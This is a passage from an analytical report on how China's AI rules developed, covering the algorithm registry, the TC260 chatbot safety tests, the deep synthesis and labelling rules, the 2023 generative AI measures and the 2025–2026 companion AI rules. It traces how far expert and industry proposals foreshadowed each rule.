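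The public sees only a small part of this. The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022, most of them a single page with six short answers. The social network Weibo's entry says its "hot search" algorithm adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate. This reveals little that an outsider couldn't have guessed. The CAC keeps the rest private because of concerns about trade secrets.

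The filing has since grown longer. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares China's registry with Britain's, which covers only public bodies and involves no official review. A Chinese company now also submits its business licence, identity documents for the person responsible for the algorithm, the number of monthly users and its protections for minors. It writes the security report on one of seven templates. Only the template for scheduling algorithms, the kind that assign orders to delivery riders, requires a mechanism for evaluating the algorithm's decisions. The public still gets only basic facts, such as the algorithm's name, category and purpose, in batches of Word documents with no search function.

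It is unclear how much officials can do with this material. Sheehan and Du cite a meeting in which ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully check what companies submit, though the researchers could not observe the checks.

### Who has to file

The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). The 2021 rules do not define the phrase, which the CAC had already used in a 2018 document on security assessments. *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a guide for companies by Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao, takes its definition from that document. The definition covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and similar services, as well as any other online service that gives the public a channel for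 opinions or can move people to take part in particular activities.

The two lawyers advise companies to read this broadly, since almost any service that gives information to the public may count. The first filings even included an app with parenting tips. Pi and colleagues find that in practice every AI service open to the public in China must file, wherever its developer is based.

The phrase makes the filing duty depend on whether an algorithm has a public audience, regardless of its capabilities. A company that kept a very capable model for its own researchers would apparently not have to file it.

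### From record to approval

At the end of 2022, the rules on deep synthesis extended the registry to companies that supply the technology for AI-generated media to other services, and the CAC opened a separate track for them. The more important change came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The measures on generative AI, issued that July, required chatbot providers to meet the existing filing duties and did not explicitly change the procedure. But according to Sheehan, officials began to accept a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe enough. A chatbot therefore had to wait for acceptance before launching, while a news app could file after launch.

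Registration was informal at first, with companies and regulators going back and forth over each model. Ordinary algorithms now go through an online check. Providers of large models also deal in person with the local CAC office, which consults and tests repeatedly. They submit their rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the in-person part. Even so, a company without a filing number may be unable to launch, or may face a forced takedown or a fine. Some app stores now require the number before they list a new app.

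Although ministries may not enlarge their own powers, the CAC gained something close to a licensing power without writing one into any rule. A forecaster who read only the legal texts would have missed this. One hint came in 2021, when the CAC and eight other party and government departments issued guidance on algorithms that called for severe punishment of violations found through filing. Anyone familiar with the "filing-style licensing" that Wang Youhai criticised would also have known that Chinese officials sometimes use filing duties as a form of licensing.

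### The tests

In October 2023 the standards committee TC260 began to put the safety checks in writing. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) required a company to assess its service against every clause and submit the results with its filing.

The draft allows up to 4 percent objectionable content in a sample drawn by hand from all the training data, and up to 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" content in any one source. Sheehan's summary is slightly different, giving the limit as less than 4 percent objectionable content in each dataset. At least 90 percent of the model's answers to a set of test questions must be free of all 31 listed risks. The list begins with incitement to subvert state power and includes discrimination, copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and seriously inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.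 It does not include help with building weapons or loss of human control.

A company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer had to include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model needed acceptable answers on these subjects.

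TC260 issued the requirements as a technical document on February 29, 2024 (AGORA, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, 2024). A revised version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect as a national standard on November 1, 2025.

| Subject | Draft, October 2023 | Standard in force |
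|---|---|---|
| Illegal or unhealthy content in one data source | Over 5%: source goes on a blacklist | Over 5%: company may not use the source |
| Training data sampled by hand | At least 96% acceptable | Same figure, in a reference appendix |
| Answers to test questions | At least 90% acceptable | At least 90% acceptable |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries | Same size, with weekly updates, in the appendix |
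| Test questions | At least 2,000 | Same number, with monthly updates, in the appendix |
| Models built on another model | Only if that model has a filing | No such clause among the requirements |
| Models that run on phones and other devices | Nothing | Separate section |

The main figures barely changed between the 2023 draft and the 2025 standard, so the draft predicted the standard very well. Jia Kai (2024), in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, noted that the February 2024 document was not mandatory and that its effect would depend on how regulators, companies and outside testers used it. The national standard is also only a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports filing, and Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for large models. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are less sure that officials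 can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

Outside experts clearly took part in this stage. The standard names about 40 drafting organisations, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tsinghua University. The individual drafters include Jia Kai and the law scholar Zhang Linghan. The names do not show who wrote which test. The CAC had started holding back filings by 2023, so the experts were working out how to run an approval process that already existed.

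### The registry today

By November 2025 the algorithm registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, according to Pi and colleagues. About 88 percent concerned generative AI. Three-quarters of the organisations had filed only one algorithm, while Tencent had filed the most, with 33. Some of the growth may come from subsidies, since Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm. The lists can also give early notice of a product. DeepSeek, for example, first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before it released the model that made it famous.

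The CAC keeps a separate count of approved chatbots and other generative services. The total reached 988 at the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 1,245 at the end of October, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps that call a model with an existing filing go through a simpler registration with the local CAC office, and these rose from 598 to 955 over the same four months. New filings have held steady at 120 to 133 every two months, so the CAC is clearly still approving services. The announcements count only approved services, so they don't show how many the CAC turned away or how long approval took.

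Experts may well have given the CAC the idea of a registry, but the regulator decided on its own how to use it. A forecast based on Liu's 2016 proposal would have been right about the tool, five years ahead, but wrong about its purpose. Liu wanted the public to be able to check whether a company had rigged its results, and the short entries that the CAC publishes don't make that possible. The CAC's 2018 document on security assessments was a better guide to the purpose, since it already contained the trigger phrase and probably served as the model for the security report. When a scholar proposes a new tool, looking at how the agency uses similar tools it already has can help forecast how it will use the new one.

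Proposals to limit the registry have had less success so far. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, wants the law to treat algorithm filing as a purely factual act, with clear limits on what companies must submit and better disclosure to the public. If filing were only a record, officials would have little ground for refusing a filing. Yet the national standard issued a few months later was written to support testing and filing together, and the CAC still publishes only a summary of what it collects.

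## The 2022 rules on deep synthesis

"Deep synthesis" (深度合成) is the Chinese regulatory term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. The CAC published draft rules on it in January 2022 and final rules, which extended the algorithm registry, that November. The officials who started this work were worried about face-swapped videos, known as deepfakes (深度伪造). The broader term came from a 2020 report by the technology company Tencent. This is the clearest case of a company's own researchers influencing a Chinese AI rule, though they influenced its name more than its content.

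### The face-swap video and the first rules

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the technique behind modern AI, with "fake". It comes from the username of a Reddit user who, in late 2017, used AI to put the faces of famous women onto performers in pornographic films. Deepfakes came to the attention of the Chinese public in February 2019, when a user called "Face Change Bro" (换脸哥) uploaded a clip from a 1994 television series in which he had replaced the face of the actress Athena Chu with that of another actress, Yang Mi. According to Sheehan, the clip spread immediately and set off arguments about copyright, actors' incomes and AI ethics. Within two days the user had taken it down and apologised. He asked people to respect copyright and "likeness rights", which let people control how others use their image.

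In April 2019, two months after the video, a legislative committee revising the draft Civil Code proposed a ban on violating likeness rights by "using information technology fabrication". The committee explained that "some ministries" had raised the problem of deepfakes and wanted the code to deal with face-swapping. The request therefore came from inside the government and, together with the scandal, it was enough to produce a clause. Sheehan dates the clause's formal adoption to June 2019, but that can only have been a step in the drafting, since the National People's Congress passed the code in May 2020 and it took effect in January 2021.

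In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Journalists and users complained about privacy and the risk of misinformation, and the CAC's deputy director had to answer questions about regulating it. In November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audio and video. These banned the use of deep learning to create or spread fake news, and required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information" made with it. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a "slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao. It was unclear which applications they covered and how companies should label content.

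The November 2019 rules were a good guide to the 2022 rules, which repeated both duties in more detail. In January 2020, the Cyberspace Technical Committee began collecting examples of deepfake software for the CAC.

Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media drew on American sources, despite the growing tension between the two countries. The first, in Science and Technology Daily in August 2018, described a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to identify fake videos. When Beijing Youth Daily covered the face-swap scandal, it cited a video explainer from the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan's employer. Other articles used technical research from New York University, reports by American think tanks, and a fake video of Barack Obama that Buzzfeed made with the director Jordan Peele. Someone following the American debate could have foreseen that deepfakes would become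 an issue in China, but would have had to read the CAC's own rules to guess how it would respond.

### Tencent's case against "deepfake"

Tencent owns WeChat, the app that many Chinese people use for messages and payments, as well as streaming services, a film studio and some of the most successful online games. AI-generated media could be useful in all of them. By early 2020 the government had clearly chosen deepfakes as a target, and a strict rule could have damaged Tencent's business in AI-generated media before it had properly begun.

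In May, Tencent Research Institute published its *AI-Generated Content Development Report 2020*, whose subtitle described 2020 as the first year of deep synthesis's commercialisation. According to Sheehan, the institute called it "amateur and unscientific" to use "deepfake", a word for deception, for all AI-generated media, and argued that the word unfairly stigmatised the technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral term for both harmful and harmless uses, and described possible applications in entertainment, education and healthcare.

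The institute described the Reddit origins of the word "deepfake" and the threats of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and accepted that some regulation might prove necessary. Much of its report covered bills in the United States and Europe, existing Chinese rules, detection technology and self-regulation by companies. But the institute denied that deep synthesis would erode truth in society or threaten world order, and asked governments to be tolerant and prudent and not to rush into regulation. Sheehan thinks these arguments suited Tencent but had some basis, because Chinese writers were using the loaded word for many different applications.

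Tencent continued its campaign that summer. On July 10 Si Xiao, also known as Jason Si, launched a company white paper on AI at a conference. Si was both the institute's dean and a Tencent vice president, according to Tencent Research Institute (2020), so the institute's reports were not disinterested. In his speech he mentioned a virtual singer that Tencent had launched for Children's Day, with a voice close to a real person's. He also called for laws and ethical norms that would make AI "knowable, controllable, usable and reliable", wording close to Xi Jinping's in 2018.

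The Tencent AI white paper (2020) uses a section title to ask lawmakers to consider international competition and the technology's economic and social value, and to let companies try things out first. *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* (Hao, 2020) noted that Tencent was urging regulators to "be prudent". *Deepfakes for Good*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives examples of good uses, including body doubles for dead actors, lip movements that match a dubbed voice, and synthetic speech for people who have lost their own to motor neurone disease. Tencent also counted Zao among the legitimate uses, less than a year after the app prompted the CAC's first rule.

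Three days after the launch, Tencent Research Institute published an article on the new Civil Code, *AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典,一文解读趋势、前景与治理* (2020). According to its title, "AI deep synthesis" had entered the code for the first time. The clause refers to fabrication by means of information technology, so the institute was applying its new term to a law that used different words.

### What the rules require

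DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) gives the draft of January 28, 2022 in English, and AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* gives the final text. The CAC, MIIT and the police ministry signed the final version on November 25, 2022. The CAC put it online on December 11, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), and it took effect on January 10, 2023.

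The rules define deep synthesis as any technology that uses "generative and synthesizing algorithms" to make text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. This includes face swaps, writing tools, question-and-answer systems, text-to-speech, music, image repair and three-dimensional modelling. The main duties in the Chinese text on the State Council's website fall into four areas.

**Consent.** A company that offers tools for editing faces or voices must prompt its users to tell the person whose face or voice they are editing and to get that person's separate consent. The company does not have to check that users do this.

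**Security assessment.** Companies must assess the security of tools that generate or edit faces and voices, or that depict objects and scenes which might affect national security, the national image or the public interest. They can do this themselves or hire a specialist body.

**Watermarks.** Providers must add a technical mark to everything that people make with their service, without interfering with its use, and keep logs.

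**Visible labels.** A provider must also label content conspicuously where it might confuse or mislead the public. This applies to text that imitates a human writer, synthetic voices, generated or altered faces, realistic virtual scenes, and other services that substantially change information. For everything else, the provider only has to give users a way to add such a label.

Providers must also verify users' identities, review what users type in and what the system produces, and correct rumours that people spread with the service. App stores must check that an app's security assessment and filing are complete.

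The final text differs from the draft in several ways.

| Subject | Draft, January 2022 | Final text, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible labels | On all the listed types of content | Only where the public might be confused or misled |
| Content found without a required label | Provider must stop its spread until it has a label | Duty removed, but nobody may delete, alter or hide labels |
| Consent for faces and voices | For "significant" editing functions | For any editing function |
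| Suppliers of the technology | Same duties as service providers | Separate category with fewer duties |
| False content | General ban on false information | Separate ban on fake news, with limits on reposting |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | No amounts, existing laws apply |

Most of these changes helped companies. For example, a company that only supplies a model to other firms no longer has to verify the identity of the people who use it, or label what they make. The changes on consent and fake news made the rules stricter for companies. No public record shows who asked for which change. Companies may have lobbied during the consultation, or MIIT may have asked for looser terms before it signed.

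### How far the report shaped the rules

Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. Over the next eighteen months some policy writers began using the term, and in January 2022, twenty months after the report, it appeared in the title of the draft rules. The party's December 2020 outline of legal work used "deepfakes". The CAC's explanatory note to the draft uses "deepfakes" only when it refers to the outline. Somebody at the CAC, or advising it, must have decided to replace the party's term with Tencent's.

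The term "deep synthesis" was so rare before 2020 that its appearance in the rules is very unlikely to be a coincidence. How it reached the drafters is unknown. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it directly, or that officials may have picked it up from policy articles without caring where it came from, but does not choose between the two explanations.

The CAC also had reasons to prefer the new term. According to its note, it wanted to draw "red lines" against fraud and defamation but also to promote lawful use of the technology, and a title about fakes would not have suited a rule that covers music and image repair. Some of the language was already in its earlier rules, which, according to the note, covered "generative and synthesizing" algorithms and audio and video made by "deep learning, virtual reality" and other new technologies. The definition of deep synthesis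 combines the two phrases. So Tencent may have supplied a convenient name for a rule the CAC would have written in much the same way.

Sheehan also suggests that the report may have widened the rules. Officials had been thinking mainly about face swaps until Tencent described many other kinds of AI-generated media to show how useful the technology was. The CAC then regulated those as well, including text and image enhancement. Sheehan adds that the regulators may have planned a broad rule anyway. The 2021 rules on recommendation are some evidence for this because they include a broad category of generative algorithms, but the CAC wrote them after Tencent's report, so this evidence is inconclusive.

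If Sheehan's suggestion is right, the report partly backfired. Tencent wanted officials to treat AI-generated media as a normal industry, but they responded by subjecting the whole industry to watermarks, identity checks and security assessments. The rules' definition of deep synthesis includes text generation, so they technically already covered ChatGPT when OpenAI released it five days after the ministries signed them. Overall, Sheehan thinks the report may have contributed to a rule that was more far-reaching but somewhat less severe. The evidence that it made the rule less severe is thin, because the CAC did not wait, although the institute had asked it to, and the softer provisions in the final text appeared more than two years after the report.

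### From the 2022 labels to the 2025 measures

The duty to label has outlasted the arguments about the term. It began as one vague requirement in November 2019. The 2022 rules divided it into hidden marks and visible labels but did not specify their format. In August 2023 TC260 published a technical guide with wording for visible notices and instructions for hidden watermarks that identify the provider.

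The CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued separate measures on labelling in March 2025. These took effect on September 1, 2025, together with a mandatory national standard on how to apply the labels. Providers must put a visible label on content that falls under the 2022 list, so the test of whether the public might be confused still applies. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata to record that the content is AI-generated and who produced it.

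The larger change is that platforms where people share content must check the metadata of uploaded files and tell viewers when content is AI-generated. If the metadata shows nothing, the platform labels content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares that it is, and as suspected when the platform only detects traces of AI. The 2022 draft had required providers to stop the spread of unlabelled content, but the CAC dropped that duty from the final text. A milder version came back three years later, requiring a warning instead of a block. Forecasters should therefore keep track of clauses dropped from drafts, since regulators may return to them.

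People's Daily Online (2025) presented the labelling rules as a response to people who misuse AI and deep synthesis to spread disinformation. The 2022 rules remain in force, and a guide for companies by Han Kun Law Offices (2026) treats them as imposing separate duties, which may apply to short-video platforms, AI dubbing and virtual idols.

Evidence on compliance is scarce and mostly comes from interested parties. In June 2023, five months after the 2022 rules took effect, Xiao Zihao of the AI security company RealAI told Xinmin Weekly (2023) that quite a few websites had begun to act on the rules for AI content, but he gave no figures. He said his company, which works on deepfake detection, looks for traces of editing or odd behaviour, such as a person not blinking for a long time. He said its main methods were 99.9% accurate on public datasets, but that fakes were improving and traditional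 methods were becoming less effective.

If detection becomes less reliable, officials have more reason to want content labeled at the source. But labels work only if whoever makes the content cooperates. A fraudster can use a model that adds no marks, or strip the marks out, which the rules forbid but can't prevent. In September 2026, a year after the 2025 measures took effect, two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were still calling for more action. They argued that deepfakes were becoming a major source of risk to public information and individual rights, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026).

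### Company researchers and professors

The Fudan researchers used the word "deepfakes" even though they published their article through the Liaowang Institute, a think tank of the state news agency Xinhua. Zhang Rui and Xiao Yi (2025) also used it in a Chinese journal of international politics. They divide deepfake images into four types, and only the deceptive type aims to mislead its audience. The other three, which they think can encourage positive feelings, serve publicity, entertainment or criticism. Scholars can evidently discuss harmless uses without giving up the word, which weakens Tencent's claim that it stigmatises the technology. Lawyers have been readier to adopt the regulator's term, as in Conventus Law's *Deep Synthesis Not Deepfake*, which discusses businesses that use AI to "resurrect" the dead.

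The institute's success with the term is easy to see because a new word can be traced to a date and a publisher. Professors' influence is rarely so easy to trace. According to the CAC's note to the draft, officials visited companies, research institutes and universities to study the technology. They then invited technical and legal experts from institutes and universities to a series of seminars on the rules' structure, main duties and specific content. The note does not mention any company staff being invited to the seminars, though it may be incomplete.

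The professors may thus have had more influence on the duties than Tencent did, but this cannot be checked, because the CAC named none of them and published nothing from the seminars. A count of traceable proposals will favour advisers who publish under a company's name and coin their own terms. Those advisers have an obvious commercial interest, which also makes their reports easier to read critically. The Tencent institute's description of the technology was a better guide to the rules than its recommendations.

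A forecaster who had the report in May 2020 could have guessed that a future rule might cover more than face swaps. The other main elements came from official texts. The ban on AI-made fake news and the duty to label were already in the November 2019 rules, 26 months before the draft. Ministries had raised the problem of face-swapping without consent in the 2019 Civil Code debate, and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 required separate consent for handling biometric data. The security assessment had a precedent in the CAC's 2018 document on the subject. A forecaster who relied only on the institute's advice would have expected a lighter rule, and probably a later one.

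Outside specialists were also sending the government proposals that the public could not read. Yan Xiaoling, another specialist in the June 2023 Xinmin Weekly article, thought that AI models open to the public should have to pass baseline tests, just as pupils must pass a basic examination before leaving school. Yan's team was already submitting proposals for such tests to the relevant departments, four months before TC260 published its draft requirements for chatbots.

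## The chatbot rules of 2023 and the companion AI rules drafted in 2025

While Yan's team was submitting its proposals in June 2023, the CAC was rewriting its first rule on chatbots. The April draft had required everything a model produced to be true and accurate, but the July text required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the CAC also drafted and revised rules for companion AI, meaning chatbots that act as a friend, partner or relative. Both drafts are public, so anyone can compare them with the final rules and with what critics wrote in between. The critics foresaw some of the clauses that the CAC would relax, but their writing was less useful for predicting which clauses it would tighten.

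### The April 2023 draft

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, CAC officials thought the deep synthesis rules were insufficient. As Sheehan explains, a label helps people who watch a faked video but does little about the other worries a general-purpose chatbot raises. The rules also covered only internet services, so they did not apply to models that ran offline.

By February 2023, before issuing a new rule, officials had told Tencent and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, to keep ChatGPT off their platforms, according to law professor Angela Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On April 11 the CAC published its draft measures on generative AI and asked for comments by May 10 (DigiChina, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*).

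The draft covered nearly the same applications as the deep synthesis rules but added duties on training data and output. It required companies to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Sheehan doubted that anyone could meet this standard, because language models learn from millions of websites and sometimes invent facts. If a model produced banned content, the company had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat.

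### The July 2023 text

The CAC and six other ministries and agencies published the final version on July 13, and it took effect on August 15. The new title included the word "interim".

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public only, with research and internal use excluded (Art. 2) |
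| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Company guarantees truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Effective measures to improve them (Art. 7) |
| Banned output | Retraining within three months (Art. 15) | Correction and retraining, with no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end service, even for breaches of business or social ethics (Art. 19) | Only for illegal acts, and a warning or limited functions may be enough (Art. 14) |
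| Assessment and filing before launch | All services to the public (Art. 6) | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | No amounts, existing laws apply (Art. 21) |
| Support for industry | One short article (Art. 3) | Further articles on cooperation, chips, data and computing power (Arts. 5 and 6) |

Nearly every change in the table helped companies. Angela Zhang describes the change on accuracy as a move from strict liability towards a negligence standard. One false answer was a breach under the draft, but the final text lets a company defend itself by showing that it took suitable precautions. The change in scope mattered just as much, because a laboratory could now build and test a model without complying until it offered the model to the public.

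Commentators in several countries saw the same shift. Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun compared the draft and final texts (2023) and found the final duties more restrained. Kawashima (2025), a law professor at Kobe University, describes a sharp turn away from a draft built around control.

But some of the relief had little practical effect. The new filing clause seemed to free many chatbots from review before launch, yet officials soon turned filing into an approval process and applied it to almost every service offered to the public. Companies still had to uphold "core socialist values" and answer for what their models produced, and the political content rules did not change.

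### Who asked for the changes

Experts discussed the draft unusually openly. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes to the strictest clauses. Large technology companies quietly lobbied for similar changes. The only company Singer and Sheehan name is Baidu, which had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month before the draft came out. They conclude that the final text reflected many of the experts' suggestions.

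They do not say who took part in the roundtables or who proposed which wording. They mention Zhang Linghan, the best-known scholar in this story, as the author of an article published the day after the final rule. The article's title borrowed a phrase common in party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The article explains a decision the ministries had already made, so it can't show that Zhang influenced them, although Zhang may well have been advising them earlier.

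Law firms' advice is easier to trace. Han Kun, a Beijing firm that advises companies, published suggestions on the April draft, according to its later comparison of the two versions (2023). In *平衡与发展* (2023), lawyers at the same firm wrote that the CAC had adopted public comments when it excluded research and internal use. They thought the exclusion would reassure the many businesses that wanted to use AI models for their own staff. Lawyers with paying clients have some reason to present consultation as effective, but the new clause does address a practical worry about which uses the rules cover.

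A company can also reach officials without submitting a comment. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) reports that Baidu's head, Robin Li, has sat on China's top political advisory body and used the position in 2022 to propose rules favourable to self-driving cars. Nobody has shown that Baidu used this channel to change the 2023 draft, but outsiders would find such influence hard to see.

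### Alarm over ChatGPT and the arrival of the planners

The ministries may have softened the rule mainly because China's leaders were worried about the country's AI industry. Singer and Sheehan describe how ChatGPT convinced officials that Chinese AI had fallen behind, despite years of heavy investment. In October 2022 the United States had also restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train large models. Chinese companies later coped better than expected, partly because they had stockpiled chips, but nobody knew at the time that they would.

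The economy was also doing badly. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Protests against pandemic lockdowns in late 2022 had made recovery more urgent. Investors were still nervous after the government's campaign against the technology industry, which had wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of the largest companies. Angela Zhang therefore reads the final measures partly as a message to investors, and to officials and judges, who would now expect a lenient approach.

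The NDRC entered AI rulemaking in this setting and was the second agency to sign the July measures. Singer and Sheehan note that the order of signatures partly reflects a ministry's standing in the Chinese system and can affect its budget and its officials' careers. The NDRC was also trying to establish a general review of how new regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence. If the review works as intended, a CAC draft has to satisfy economic planners as well as content regulators.

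Angela Zhang describes the NDRC, MIIT and MOST as counterweights to the CAC, and the July text as a compromise reached after intense negotiation between the CAC and other authorities. A small change to Article 1 supports this account. The final text adds the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to the draft's list of legal bases. MOST is the main ministry responsible for that law, and a ministry is more likely than a company to have asked for this addition.

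Outside pressure and official alarm would each have made the text milder, so its mildness alone can't show which mattered more. The dates help a little. The release of ChatGPT, the chip controls and the slump all came before April 2023, yet the CAC still published a severe draft that month. Something therefore changed between April and July, when critics could read the text and other ministries negotiated over it. Leaders who feared falling behind would have wanted an easier rule, but they are unlikely to have known that three months was too short to retrain a large model. Companies, academics and the ministries' own technical institutes, such as CAICT, did know. Most likely the alarm made the CAC willing to give way, and people with technical knowledge, inside and outside the government, showed it which requirements to relax.

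Whichever group had more influence, a forecaster who followed the Chinese debate in spring 2023 could have predicted that the accuracy duties would change. Sheehan's study of July 10, three days before the final text came out, had already described those duties as perhaps impossible to meet and covered the argument over them.

### The cycle of control and growth

Singer and Sheehan argue that this episode fits a longer pattern, in which China's leaders favour growth when they think the country is technologically weak and tighten control when they feel it is strong. The state of the economy has a similar effect, since a government can restrain companies more easily while the economy is growing.

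They divide the years since 2017 into four periods. The first, up to early 2020, began with the national AI plan and brought heavy investment and little regulation, with MOST in the lead. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, up from 11% the year before. In the second period, from 2020 to late 2022, the CAC dominated. Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and the government restrained its technology companies and issued the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. In the third period, which began with the release of ChatGPT, China tried to catch up, and the NDRC gained influence while the CAC lost some.

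The fourth period began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to the best American ones. That restored the leaders' confidence, but the economy was still weak. Confidence and the economy had risen and fallen together in the earlier periods, so Singer and Sheehan thought policy would now be harder to predict. By July 2025 they saw some signs of tighter control: some DeepSeek employees had reportedly surrendered their passports, provincial officials were screening the company's potential investors, and the government had issued new rules on labelling AI content.

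The theory fits the broad sequence well, but it rests on little more than one full swing in policy. Outsiders can't measure the leadership's confidence directly, so analysts may infer it from the same policies they want to explain. Singer and Sheehan also offer a different reason for the easing after 2023. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen does less damage to the party than a post that millions share. If officials came to see chatbots as less dangerous, they might have eased the rules without feeling weak.

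Angela Zhang gives a more lasting reason for leniency. She argues that the Chinese state has little interest in strict regulation because it invests in AI companies, supplies some of them with data and buys their products. The harms of AI had also not yet threatened social stability. On this view, the government would become stricter after visible harm, regardless of its concerns about competition with the United States. The case of companion AI partly supports this view.

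### The companion AI draft of December 2025

On December 27, 2025, the CAC published draft measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services and invited comments until January 25. In a commentary on the draft, Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei of Han Kun (2026) cite media reports that some extreme incidents involving such services had made regulation more urgent. *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, points to the boom in AI toys as background to the clauses on minors.

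The full draft (2025), which the news site Huanqiu carried, covers services that imitate human personality, thinking and ways of talking to interact emotionally with users. It would bar companies from setting out to replace people's social lives, control their minds or make them addicted. Companies would have to judge each user's emotional state and degree of dependence, and intervene in extreme cases. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would have to tell the user to take a break. Companies would also have to assess their service's security once it reached a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month.

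The CAC based its 2025 draft of the companion AI rules on the compromise of July 2023, including changes that companies had welcomed. The draft's title already included "interim", and its text promised "inclusive and prudent" supervision, a phrase that the ministries had added to the chatbot rules during their revision. The draft covered only services for the public in mainland China, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* confirms that this excluded companies' internal tools and products for overseas users.

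The people involved had probably changed, however. Comments went to the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, which suggests that this bureau wrote the draft. Other bureaus appear to have drafted the rules on recommendation, deep synthesis and chatbots. A forecaster who followed only the advisers around those bureaus might have missed the experts who mattered for the companion AI rules.

### What critics expected

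ChinAI translated a critical commentary by Chen He, who manages data compliance at a large Chinese securities firm. Its title describes the big technology companies as losing sleep over the draft. Chen agreed that human-like AI was a high-risk field, but thought the duties very heavy and expected AI companies to object together. Chen does not work for one of those companies, so the article is a well-informed guess about their objections. Geopolitechs, whose author does work at a large Chinese technology company according to Ding, reported heated discussion among people in the AI field.

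Chen's main objection concerned training data. Good data is scarce, and companies use conversations with users to improve their models. The existing national standard for chatbots lets a company use these conversations by default if users can reach the opt-out switch within four clicks of the main screen. The draft required companies to get each user's separate consent first. Chen showed readers the opt-out page of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, and asked whether they would agree to this use if asked as soon as they opened the app. Few people would, so under the draft companies would lose most of this data.

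Chen expected the final version to differ a lot from the draft, as it had in 2023. Ding predicted that the CAC would weaken the requirement for training data to reflect core socialist values, because officials would find it very hard to enforce. Jia and Long thought the term "emotional interaction", on which the whole draft depended, might need clearer limits.

### The final rules of April 2026

The CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator issued the final measures on April 10, 2026 (Latham & Watkins, 2026), eleven weeks after the consultation closed (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures*, 2026). The rules took effect on July 15. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has published a complete Japanese translation, which makes a close comparison possible.

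| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuous emotional interaction, so ordinary customer service, question answering, work, study and research tools are out |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent only where they contain sensitive personal information |
| Talk of suicide | A human takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes, for example by offering help, and makes the same contact |
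| Two hours of use | Pop-up telling the user to pause | Reminder, in a pop-up or in the chat, to watch the time |
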